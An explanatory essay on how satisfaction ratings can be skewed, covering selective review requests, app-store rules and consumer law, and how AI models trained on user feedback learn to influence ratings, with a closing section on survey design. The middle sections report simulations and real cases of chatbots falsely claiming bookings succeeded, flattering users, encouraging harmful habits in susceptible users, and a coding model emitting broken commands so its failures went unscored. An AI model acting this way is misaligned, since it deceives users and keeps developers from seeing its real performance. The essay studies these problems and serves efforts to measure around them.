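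A company can also screen users without a separate question, by using a rating they gave without knowing it would serve this purpose. Helpshift's *Asking for reviews and feedback*, the documentation for a customer-support tool, suggests that developers who want to request app reviews after a support conversation do so if the user has just given the conversation 4 or 5 stars.

Software can go further and estimate satisfaction from the conversation itself. The estimates that Hong and Potteiger obtained from GPT-4.1 correlated with customers' own ratings at about 0.65. Suppose a shop with similar estimates asks only the half of its customers who score highest on them. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the top half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on the estimates, and therefore

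0.65 × 0.8 ≈ 0.52

standard deviations above it on the actual ratings. On a five-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average would go from 3.8 to about 4.3. Customers with low estimates would simply never see a prompt, so they would have nothing to object to. An outsider would need the shop's records to discover what it had done.

### What the app stores allow

In its review guidelines, Apple tells developers to request ratings through its own prompt and disallows custom ones. Users see this prompt at most three times a year in any one app, and can turn off such requests altogether. Apple also warns that it may expel developers who manipulate reviews with paid, fake or "filtered" feedback.

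Companies that sell feedback tools still suggest ways to ask mainly satisfied users within these rules. Helpshift withdrew its own review prompt after Apple's change, but its advice to wait for a rating of 4 or 5 has much the same effect. Zonka Feedback's *App Store Feedback Request Survey Template* says that Apple prohibits custom prompts that depend on satisfaction, but that developers can use a satisfaction survey to decide when to show Apple's prompt. This complies with the ban on custom prompts but is harder to reconcile with the warning about filtered feedback, because the survey filters who is asked for a rating. Apple would also struggle to detect the practice, because its prompt looks the same whether an app shows it to everyone or only to satisfied users.

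Google's guidelines for its in-app review prompt are more specific about screening. An app should not ask users any questions before or while it shows the prompt, including what they think of the app or whether they would give it five stars. Google also limits how often a user can see the prompt but doesn't publish the exact limit. On Android, however, the "Rate the App" button in Qualtrics' design opens the app's Play Store page instead of the in-app prompt, and Google's instructions on questions seem to apply only to the prompt. Google's wider policy on ratings forbids developers to inflate them by illegitimate means, such as fraud or incentives.

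Google's guidelines forbid apps from asking questions such as "Do you like this app?" before showing the Google rating prompt, and any user who sees such a question can report it. The ban doesn't stop an app from using users' behaviour to estimate who is satisfied and prompting only them. If the estimates are good, this selects satisfied users just as effectively as asking.

### What consumer law covers

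In the United States, the main rule is the Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which the consumer protection agency has enforced since October 2024. It prohibits fake reviews, certain reviews by company insiders who don't disclose the connection, and incentives that require a review to be positive or negative. Airbnb's coupon would not break the last ban, because guests received it whatever they wrote, but a coupon offered only for five-star reviews would.

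The rule also bars businesses from using groundless legal threats or intimidation to prevent or remove a negative review. If they have withheld reviews for being negative, they may not suggest that the ones on their website are most or all of those they received. This second ban covers a shop that deletes its one-star reviews and presents the rest as complete, but it doesn't seem to cover a shop that never asked its unhappy customers for reviews, because they submitted nothing to withhold.

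Some lawyers describe the rule more broadly. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, lists "gating mechanisms" among the prohibited ways to hide negative feedback. That is accurate if it means intercepting reviews customers have already submitted, but it goes beyond the rule's wording if it means choosing whom to invite. Selective requests could still count as deceptive under the older and more general FTC Act. The FTC advises marketers not to ask for reviews only from people they expect to be positive.

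So far the agency has enforced the rule sparingly. In December 2025, it sent warning letters to ten companies. According to KJK, the agency objected to conduct such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and obtaining reviews from people who had never used the product. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gave recipients five business days to say what they would do to comply. Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) notes that the letters were not findings of liability, but that violations can cost up to $53,088 each. By then the agency had alleged a violation in just one case, against Growth Cave, and DLA Piper (2025) reports that the case focused on false earnings claims. Customers can't sue under the rule, according to the FTC's answers to common questions. None of this enforcement seems to have concerned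 a company that simply asked its happiest customers for reviews.

British law defines misleading publication of reviews somewhat more broadly. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews, reviews that conceal an incentive, and publishing reviews in a misleading way. The Act's examples of misleading publication include leaving out negative reviews while publishing positive ones, and omitting relevant information about the circumstances in which someone wrote a review. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to prevent these practices. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

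The Act doesn't list selective review requests among its examples. A regulator could argue that the fact that a company invited only customers who had already said they were happy is relevant information, or could rely on the Act's general bans on misleading actions and omissions. The company could answer that its other customers were still free to write reviews. The regulator's case would be stronger if the company advertised the resulting score as the opinion of its customers in general.

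In 2017, Australia's Federal Court found that Meriton had misled the public by preventing TripAdvisor's review requests from reaching guests it expected to be critical. The court later ordered the company to pay $3 million, according to *Meriton to pay $3 million for misleading consumers on TripAdvisor*, an announcement by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which had brought the case. The published reviews may all have been genuine, but the commission objected that selecting who was asked made the apartments look better than they otherwise might have.

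The evidence against Meriton was unusually clear, since managers had told staff to alter or withhold guests' email addresses. *Meriton fined $3 million for manipulating TripAdvisor reviews* (2018) reports that Meriton withheld them when guests had problems such as broken lifts or no hot water. The commission had asked for $20 million, and Meriton had suggested less than half a million. The court also barred the company for three years from filtering the addresses it gave to TripAdvisor. The same intention would be harder to prove against a company whose software had learned to send requests after certain kinds of stay.

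These rules protect people who read published ratings. According to the National Law Review, the American rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation that someone submits to a website or platform for such reviews and that appears there. This definition covers a star rating in an app store but not a thumbs-up that only the developer can see. The app stores' rules concern their own public ratings, and the British ban applies to publishing misleading reviews.

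An AI company could therefore show its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons mainly after conversations that its software predicts users will like, and use the ratings to compare two versions of an assistant or to train the next one. This would break none of these rules on reviews, but if the company published the result as a satisfaction rate, it might mislead customers and break more general advertising laws. If it kept the figures private, its own developers would be the most likely to be misled, unless they also asked a random sample of users.

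## How an AI system trained on ratings can learn to influence them

An AI company can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it collects to train its next model. Training makes the behavior that earned good ratings more common, which can include flattery or false reassurance as well as better answers. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Researchers have watched assistants learn to flatter people and to conceal failures, but so far they have only inferred that an assistant could learn to lower expectations or to ask for a rating at the best moment.

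### How training finds what raises ratings

A language model generates text partly at random, so its replies to similar messages vary. Suppose the shop's chatbot adds "You're right to be annoyed" to 1% of its replies about late refunds. Customers give a thumbs-up to 12% of the replies with that sentence and 10% of those without it. The shop then retrains the chatbot to imitate the replies that earned a thumbs-up. The sentence is slightly more common among those replies than among all replies, so the new version uses it slightly more often.

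If the shop repeats this, each round multiplies the odds of the sentence appearing by 12/10, or 1.2. The share of replies containing it grows from 1% to about 6% after 10 rounds, 49% after 25 and 94% after 40.

Real training is more complicated, but the principle is the same. Most methods also make badly rated replies rarer, and because few users leave ratings, companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. A thumbs-up doesn't show which part of a reply the customer liked. It may have been the sympathy, the clear explanation, or a refund date that the chatbot made up. If replies with made-up dates get better ratings than replies that admit uncertainty, training will favour made-up dates.

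### Testing prompts is the same search

A company that never retrains its model can get the same result with A/B tests, which show two versions to random groups of users. If the shop tests a new greeting each week and keeps whichever gets the higher average rating, after twenty weeks the greeting may include a warning about the chatbot's limits and a remark that most customers love it. The main difference from training is that people write the greetings, so somebody could notice how a new line influences ratings, but they have little reason to check if they see only the averages.

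Software can now write the candidate instructions too. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used a tool called GEPA, in which one language model does a task and another reads the results and rewrites the instructions. In one test, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, such as that new streetlights were watching them. The scoring rewarded agreement if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI, and a sensible answer if the user was sceptical.

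The search produced instructions that openly told the model to treat the two groups differently, so Biddulph and Carroll could remove the manipulative instructions and keep the useful ones. Training the model's weights on the same scores also produced selective agreement, but the model's written reasoning rarely explained it, and it is much harder to remove only the manipulative behavior from weights. In most runs, they asked the tool to look for loopholes, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary prompt search would find this loophole.

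### When the system can change its judge

The usual mathematics of training assumes that people judge a system by a fixed standard. It represents that standard as a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what can happen if the system's actions change the standard. Their model has five parts:

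- *s* is the situation outside the person, such as whether a refund has arrived.
- *θ* is the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects their judgement, such as beliefs, moods and preferences.
- *a* is the system's action.
- A transition rule gives the chances of each new situation and each new cognitive state after an action.
- A reward function *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; *θ*) gives the score that a person in state *θ* would assign when action *a* turns situation *s* into *s*′.

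If the person scores every step as it happens, training over *H* steps maximises the expected value of

Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; *θ*ₜ).

An AI system trained on ratings can raise the total of a person's ratings by doing things the person already values, or by putting them in a state where they give higher scores.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one at −100. It turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further one at +100. If leaving him alone earns 0, showing him conspiracy theories for *H* steps earns

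−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

This is positive from three steps onwards, so a system that maximises the total will convert Bob even though he would have objected at the start.

The result changes if Bob gives his scores at the end. By then he is a believer and scores even the first conspiracy theory at +100, so converting him raises the total score after a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard training on human feedback, in which people judge a reply after reading it. An end-of-chat survey is similar, because the customer judges the whole conversation after the chatbot has influenced their beliefs and mood.

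Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it changes how the person's cognitive state develops, compared with the system doing nothing. This definition also covers welcome influence, such as teaching. They compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them. Some rewarded influence that people might not want, and others were so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that these problems are possible but not how common they are.

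### Influencing reports and influencing preferences

A study of satisfaction ratings has to separate what people want from the other things that affect their ratings, but *θ* in this model combines them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that methods for learning what people want also pick up their moods, biases and mistaken beliefs. Suppose an assistant fails to book a flight but tells the customer that it succeeded, and she gives it a thumbs-up. The false report changed her belief about what happened, and therefore her rating, but she still wants the flight as much as before. If the assistant instead persuaded her that she doesn't enjoy travelling, it would change a preference.

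If the system led the customer to believe she had a ticket, she will probably withdraw her approval when she finds out at the airport that she doesn't. If it led her to lose interest in travel, later information may not change her rating, which makes this kind of influence harder to detect from ratings. Training only on the thumbs-up doesn't favor either kind of influence over the other.

The kinds of influence a system can learn depend on its optimisation horizon, the length of time over which it is trained to maximise ratings. A system trained on the rating of a single reply can learn to flatter, but it can't learn a plan that needs five replies. Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow ones time to work.

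For example, suppose that users rate every reply and that a chatbot lowers their expectations with a modest opening. The opening reduces the first rating by 0.3 points. The next replies then exceed expectations, which raises their ratings by 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on. The gain halves each time as expectations catch up.

| Replies counted in training | Total effect of the modest opening |
|---|---|
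| 1 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.00 |
| 4 | +0.05 |
| 5 | +0.075 |

Training would discourage the modest opening if it counted only one or two replies and encourage it if it counted four or more. Changing what someone enjoys presumably takes even longer.

A longer horizon can also discourage influence that lowers later ratings, though no single horizon removes every incentive to influence people. If a false promise raises the first rating by 0.3 points but lowers the fifth by a full point, when the customer discovers the truth, only training that counts at least five replies will discourage it. Carroll and colleagues make this point with clickbait, which gets clicks today but erodes readers' trust in the site. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

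Long-term outcomes have also been hard to optimize for in practice. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Ash, their company Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. Choosing replies that were predicted to bring users back days later achieved little, because the predictions barely differed between possible replies. The team made more progress when it combined that goal with signals from users' next few messages, such as agreement or a new insight. An assistant could therefore come to serve a long-term goal through short-term reactions that are easier to influence.

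### The 2024 simulations

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the whole training loop to see what a chatbot would learn. No real users took part. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings, in four settings:

- In *therapy-talk*, users described a harmful habit or urge, such as gambling or violence, and wanted encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it.
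- In *booking-assistance*, users wanted a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool failed.
- In *action-advice*, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to play down the risks, because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and then gave higher ratings.
- In *political-questions*, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' views, including extreme ones.

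The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training kept nearly all its answers harmless at first. A simulated user scored each of its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then collected new conversations with the updated model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

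The booking assistant is the clearest example of how training can raise ratings without improving service. Users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and they tended to give low ratings when the assistant told them. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it acted as if it hadn't tried to book yet, for instance by asking for more details. It also tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

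Williams and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but more often steered users away from booking, a behaviour the filter was worse at recognising. Adding standard safety examples also did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

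In another experiment, only some of the therapy users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the rest gave them to sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while still advising everyone else properly. The notes it received on each user described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but in a variant with equal numbers of both groups, it learned to tell them apart just by their favourite colour.

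Averages would hide this kind of targeting. If 98 users in 100 get good advice, a tester who samples ordinary conversations will see little wrong. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as the original on public tests for flattery and toxic language.

The setup made exploitation easier than it would be in practice. The booking tool failed every time, and the researchers had instructed the models that played susceptible users to reward harmful encouragement. Real users rate only a small share of their conversations, and those with the same weakness would rate less consistently than the simulated users, so a real system would need far more data to single out 2% of users. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a few real users behave like the simulated susceptible ones. They also point to a 2024 study by Wen and others, in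 which training on human judgements taught models to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people had access to. The updated model had learned to please users too much, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

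The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

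User reactions influenced the release as well as the training. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts. The A/B test was not an independent check on the training, because both relied on whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would probably do well in that test.

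OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported that the company was putting growing emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when there was good reason to.

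### What happened with other real users

Meta has published a more controlled test. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would attach a heart emoji to its messages. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned real users to them.

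| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The training didn't distinguish hearts given for a pleasant farewell from hearts given for a useful answer. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and the high-weight version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. The high-weight version's helpfulness score, as predicted by a separate reward model, fell by 16%.

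The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts, though. If a message with "bye" gets twice as many hearts as average, increasing the share of such messages by about 2 percentage points should raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% rise must have come from other changes, and the researchers point to a more cheerful tone, which users may have enjoyed. Hearts were also so rare, at about one per thousand messages, that the rise amounted to 28 more per 100,000 messages, which is weak evidence about how satisfied the users who gave no hearts were.

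*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company Cursor retrains its coding assistant, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Composer has to issue a correctly formatted command to read a file or run a program, and Cursor originally discarded any example with a badly formatted one. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data.

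Training can produce this without the model planning it. Failed attempts became rarer because they received bad scores, but broken commands received no score, so their share of the responses to difficult tasks grew. This is similar to a shop no longer asking unhappy customers for ratings, except that the model's own behaviour determined which cases counted. Cursor solved the problem by scoring broken commands as failures.

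Composer also began asking users more questions instead of making risky changes to their code, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the scoring again. Some of those questions may have been useful, so a manager who saw only fewer complaints about bad edits could have thought the change was an improvement.

A signal that seems to measure welfare can mislead in the same way. Zhu and colleagues compared different goals for their mental health chatbot in simulated conversations. Choosing replies only to make users agree achieved 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that the full mix of 26 signals did. But when the chatbot aimed for agreement and similar reactions, users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. The researchers concluded that users were revealing less, and that the drop in visible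 distress did not mean they felt better. The team used the full mix to train the version it released, and more users came back in a live A/B test, but return visits don't show whether users were better off.

Some developers have become more cautious about training directly on ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes Meta's work on conversational characters, reports that models trained to predict a thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target. They gave higher scores to long answers than to clarifying questions, because users often wait for a final answer before rating. They also scored flattery highly, because people tend to give a thumbs-up during friendly goodbyes. After trying to train directly on these predictions and failing, the developers used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

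Ranking still selects for whatever earns ratings, but it can only choose among answers the model already gives. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained the model directly on the same mix of signals they had used for ranking, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much substance.

### Underselling and timing

The evidence so far supports some claims about learned influence much better than others.

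| Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Flattery | A released product (GPT-4o) and simulations |
| Keeping failures from being scored | A released product (Composer) |
| Hiding failures from the user | Simulations |
| Targeting susceptible users | Simulations |
| Ending conversations to earn reactions | A live test (Meta AI) |
| Lowering expectations in advance | Inferred |
| Choosing when to request a rating | Inferred |

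An assistant could plausibly learn to undersell itself because it can describe itself and its task in many ways. If users gave higher ratings when it said "This may take me a few minutes" before a ten-second job, training would favour the phrase. But modest descriptions can also lower ratings, so an assistant might learn to boast instead, depending on what users are asked and how easily they can check the result.

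An assistant can learn when to request a rating only if it has some control over the request. Many chatbots have indirect control, because the survey appears when the conversation ends and the assistant can end it. If conversations that stop just after a "thank you" earn better ratings, training will favour stopping there, even if the customer still needs a return label. Meta's chatbot, with its repeated goodbyes, is a similar case, but it had no rating request to schedule because users could give a heart at any time. It had learned to produce the kind of message that people tend to reward.

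### What users notice that other evaluators miss

One response to these problems would be to stop using user feedback and have other AI models judge the answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that this would lose useful information. They collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user objected to or corrected an answer. They asked two language models to improve each answer, once with the user's comment and once without. These are the shares of revisions that dealt with the problem.

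| | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers also showed each pair of revisions to a strong AI judge, without the user's comment. When only the revision based on the comment had dealt with the problem, the judge preferred it in 34% of the larger model's pairs and 54% of the smaller model's. In the rest, it chose the other revision or called a tie. Because the judge overlooked the same errors as the model, a company that relied on such a judge could conclude that user feedback was useless.

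The figures from real conversations are uncertain because another AI model judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, in a second experiment where the researchers had planted the errors. In that experiment, the comments raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%.

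These were written objections, and many explained what was wrong. A thumbs-up contains much less information, and the evidence for its value is weaker. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. People who already like a product may both give more hearts and stay longer, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users stay.

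Negative reactions may be more informative than positive ones. OpenAI still thinks a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. After Cursor trained an earlier version of Composer on live reactions, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages in an A/B test. The model could have just learned to avoid complaints, but 2.3% more of its edits also stayed in users' code, which is harder to achieve by being agreeable.

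## Measuring satisfaction so that the system cannot steer the answer

Users' ratings contain information that a company can't easily get elsewhere, so it has reason to keep collecting them even if its AI system may learn to influence them. The company then has to find out whether a higher average rating reflects a better experience or only a change in how users answer. Experiments can sometimes distinguish the two, and careful survey design can limit the system's influence on the ratings.

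### Before or after the experience

Yadin, Munichor and colleagues (2026), in *Haunted by a Bad Review*, tested how other customers' reviews affect people's own ratings. In their first study, people who read negative reviews before trying a product gave it 2.91 stars on average, compared with 3.33 for those who read positive reviews and 3.40 for those who read none.

People who had read the negative reviews might have enjoyed the product less, or they might have enjoyed it just as much and given a lower rating because other customers had. To separate these possibilities, the researchers had some people read the reviews only after they had finished with the product. By then, the reviews could no longer affect the experience of using it, only what people said about it, whether they sincerely revised their opinion or just followed the crowd.

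In an invented example, the average rating is 3.4 among people who read no reviews, 3.2 among those who read negative reviews after the experience and 2.9 among those who read them before it. The 0.2 gap between the first two groups is a change only in what people report. The further 0.3 drop in the third group is a change in the experience itself. Yadin and colleagues found both kinds of change.

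Yadin, Munichor and Stockheim suggested in *Tell me what you read, and I will tell you what you will experience*, an earlier version of the work, that negative reviews draw attention to a product's faults, which people then notice more when they use it. Ofir and Simonson found something similar among customers who knew they would have to give a rating. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

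The lack of an effect from positive reviews may be less general than it looks. *Not so positive, please!* found that positive reviews did influence people's opinions of a product after they had used it. Whether the reviews raised or lowered opinions depended on how well the product performed, and the effect was strongest when the product performed badly. If positive reviews raise some ratings and lower others, averaging over good and bad experiences could easily hide the effect.

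Information that people get after an experience doesn't always change their ratings. In a wine-tasting experiment, people who learned something negative about a wine before tasting it rated it lower than people who learned something positive. The difference disappeared when people got the information after tasting but before rating. But Colliander, Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen found in 2023 that late information did affect ratings of a chocolate bar and a newly released horror film. WARC's *Online customer ratings continue to influence post-purchase* reports that other people's ratings changed participants' own ratings and their opinion of the quality. It also reports that overall satisfaction rose after positive ratings but did not fall significantly after negative ones. The Advertising Research Foundation describes the positive group as seeing its ratings before the experience, which would make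 the two groups hard to compare.

The shop can use the same design to test its own messages. It could show the warning about the chatbot's limits to one random group of customers before the chat, to another between the chat and the survey, and to a third not at all. If the warning raises ratings just as much when customers see it after the chat, it can't have done so by making the chat more pleasant.

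### When the numbers change their meaning

A rating can also rise because people have started to use the scale differently. Health researchers test for this recalibration by asking patients, after treatment, to rate their earlier condition again. They call this a then-test. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, which followed patients for six months after brain tumour surgery, a nurse told them not to try to remember and copy their old answers, but to judge their earlier condition as they now saw it. Patients are then supposed to apply today's standards to both conditions, so that

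observed change = (score after − re-rated earlier score) + (re-rated earlier score − original score).

The first bracket is the change measured by a single standard, and the second is the recalibration.

*How peoples' ratings of dental implant treatment change over time?* applied the test to 98 patients. They filled in a questionnaire about how much their teeth and mouth troubled them, where a lower score meant less trouble.

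| Treatment | Patients | Before | "Before", re-rated later | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowns | 72 | 31.5 | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Bridges | 12 | 41.6 | 38.8 | 19.7 |
| Overdentures | 14 | 56.9 | 45.3 | 18.7 |
| All | 98 | 36.4 | 32.4 | 12.7 |

Scores improved by 23.7 points overall. But patients looking back rated their earlier condition 4.0 points better than they had at the time, so the improvement by their later standard was only 19.7 points. This recalibration was largest among patients with overdentures, which are removable dentures held in place by implants. It accounted for 11.6 of the 38.2 points by which their scores improved, or about 30%, although there were only 14 such patients. For crowns and bridges, the recalibration could be due to chance.

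The patients may have become more lenient, or they may have forgotten how bad things were. A then-test can't distinguish the two, because it relies on memory. The wish to believe that an expensive treatment was worthwhile is a less likely explanation, because it should have made patients remember their earlier condition as worse. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* points out that the method also assumes people think about the two questions in the same way if they answer them close together. The study examined the thinking behind patients' answers and concluded that the then-test replaces one set of biases with another.

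A meta-analysis of then-test studies published up to 2005 found effects ranging from 0.08 to 0.32 standard deviations, which would be the same number of points on a five-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1. Those effects are small for a patient recovering from surgery, but a team with a satisfaction target might consider a rise of that size a success. Shop customers have much less reason than patients to revise their standards, so their recalibration may well be smaller.

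Anchoring vignettes do not rely on memory. Researchers describe an invented person's situation and ask every respondent to rate it. Because everyone rates the same situation, differences between the ratings show how people use the scale. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) credits the approach to King and others, who introduced it in 2004.

The shop could describe a customer, Dana, who asked about a late parcel, got an instant reply with the wrong delivery date, and received the parcel two days after that date. Suppose customers in March think Dana would give the chatbot 2.6 out of 5, and customers in April think she would give it 2.8. If their own ratings rose by 0.4 over the same period, about half of that rise would seem to come from customers using the scale more generously.

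That subtraction is valid only if customers apply the same standard to Dana as to themselves, and if customers in both months understand her story the same way. Rating Dana could also influence how customers rate their own chat, so the shop could ask about her after they have rated it, or ask a separate random group. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) used a similar precaution. Participants rated invented lives from 0 to 10 and also chose between gambles on those lives, and one group chose first to reduce the ratings' effect on its choices.

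Random assignment solves part of the problem without extra questions. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* examines what researchers can learn when people use the scale differently, as long as those differences are unrelated to the causes being studied. If the shop randomly assigns customers to two chatbots, generous raters are equally likely to get either one. But this protects only against habits customers already have. If one chatbot makes people use the scale more generously, its ratings will rise and the shop won't be able to tell why from random assignment alone.

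### Whether a lower standard is a benefit

A then-test or a vignette can show that customers have become easier to please, but philosophers disagree about whether such people are better off. If being satisfied means judging that something meets one's standard, people can benefit from having a mistaken standard corrected, as when a shop tells customers how long refunds take.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron objects that people's choice of standard is partly arbitrary. Someone can reasonably be dissatisfied with her life when she compares it with what she once hoped for, and satisfied with the same life when she compares it with what most people have. If neither comparison is correct, a company that moves people from one to the other changes their answer without clearly making them better or worse off.

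The economist Amartya Sen raised the more worrying case of people who have long been poor or oppressed, who may resign themselves to very little and be content when they get it. A labourer who expects low pay and receives it isn't mistaken about anything, so better information wouldn't change their satisfaction rating. In some of the studies covered by *Response shifting*, patients lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment if their health did not improve much. Dialysis patients saw the treatment as a saviour but also as a barrier, because their days revolved around it. They may have been wise to adapt, but a hospital that could offer more convenient sessions shouldn't take their contentment as a sign that they don't need them.

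One practical test of an attempt to change expectations is whether the information was accurate. Honest information can also be more popular. Hu, Gaertig and Dietvorst found in 2024 that customers preferred an estimated range, such as 40 to 50 minutes, to a single figure of 45 minutes, and were more satisfied with the estimate when it was a range. They preferred the range even to the kind of cautious single figure companies give when they pad their estimates. The finding concerns satisfaction with the estimate, not with the service.

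Accuracy is not enough, because a true statement such as "Refunds can take up to six weeks" can still mislead customers about the usual wait. Even when the information is complete, the system may have chosen it for its effect on ratings. Complete information also doesn't help with Sen's labourer, who is content because he has learned to expect little.

Another test is to tell a random group after the survey that the shop had padded its estimate, and ask whether they want to change their rating. A second group needs a neutral message and the same chance to reconsider, since some people will change any answer when invited to. If many more people lower their rating in the first group than in the second, the original ratings depended on people not knowing about the padding. The drop could also reflect anger at the padding rather than a new opinion of the refund.

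Another weakness of later approval is that influence can be effective enough to produce the approval itself, as the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories illustrates. People who have resigned themselves to bad service will also stand by their ratings. Both tests can expose deception, but a company has to look at something other than satisfaction to find out whether it is serving resigned customers badly.

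### Choosing whom to ask

A company can pick survey recipients at random before their conversations begin, so that its own choices don't bias the sample. It can also hide the list from the assistant, which then can't save its best behaviour for those customers. If the survey goes out by email, the assistant gains nothing by ending the chat while the customer is happy.

The company still has to decide whether to sample customers, conversations or questions. Kapa's *User satisfaction*, the documentation for an AI assistant that companies put on their websites, describes a survey that samples questions. Each question a user asks has a 4% chance of triggering a request for a rating from 1 to 5. A user who receives a request can't receive another for 30 days.

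This rule has an important strength, which is that the request doesn't depend on how well the conversation is going. But it reaches frequent users far more often than occasional ones. Someone who starts the month eligible and asks *n* questions has a probability of

1 − 0.96^*n*

of seeing the survey. That is 4% for one question, 34% for ten and 87% for fifty. Here is what could happen in a month with 1,000 users, if everyone who sees the survey answers it. The numbers of users and their ratings are invented.

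| | Ask one question | Ask fifty questions |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 100 |
| Average rating | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Chance of seeing the survey | 4% | 87% |
| Expected answers | 36 | 87 |

The average over all users is 3.60, but the survey gives

(36 × 3.5 + 87 × 4.5) / 123 ≈ 4.21.

Frequent users make up 10% of all users but 71% of survey responses. The survey isn't representative of questions either, because frequent users ask 85% of them. An average over questions would be about 4.35. The 30-day pause spares people repeated interruptions, but it also puts the survey result between the average over users and the average over questions.

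An assistant can influence the results of such a survey even if it doesn't control the 4% rule. If disappointed users give up after one question and satisfied users keep asking, the disappointed users will seldom see a rating request. A worse assistant might drive them away sooner without its ratings falling much.

A company can correct for this by dividing each answer's weight by the person's chance of seeing the survey. In the example, each answer from an occasional user would count for 25 people and each answer from a frequent user for about 1.15, which brings the average back to 3.60. The result is noisier, though, because 36 people now determine most of it. The company could avoid the problem by drawing a random list of users at the start of each month.

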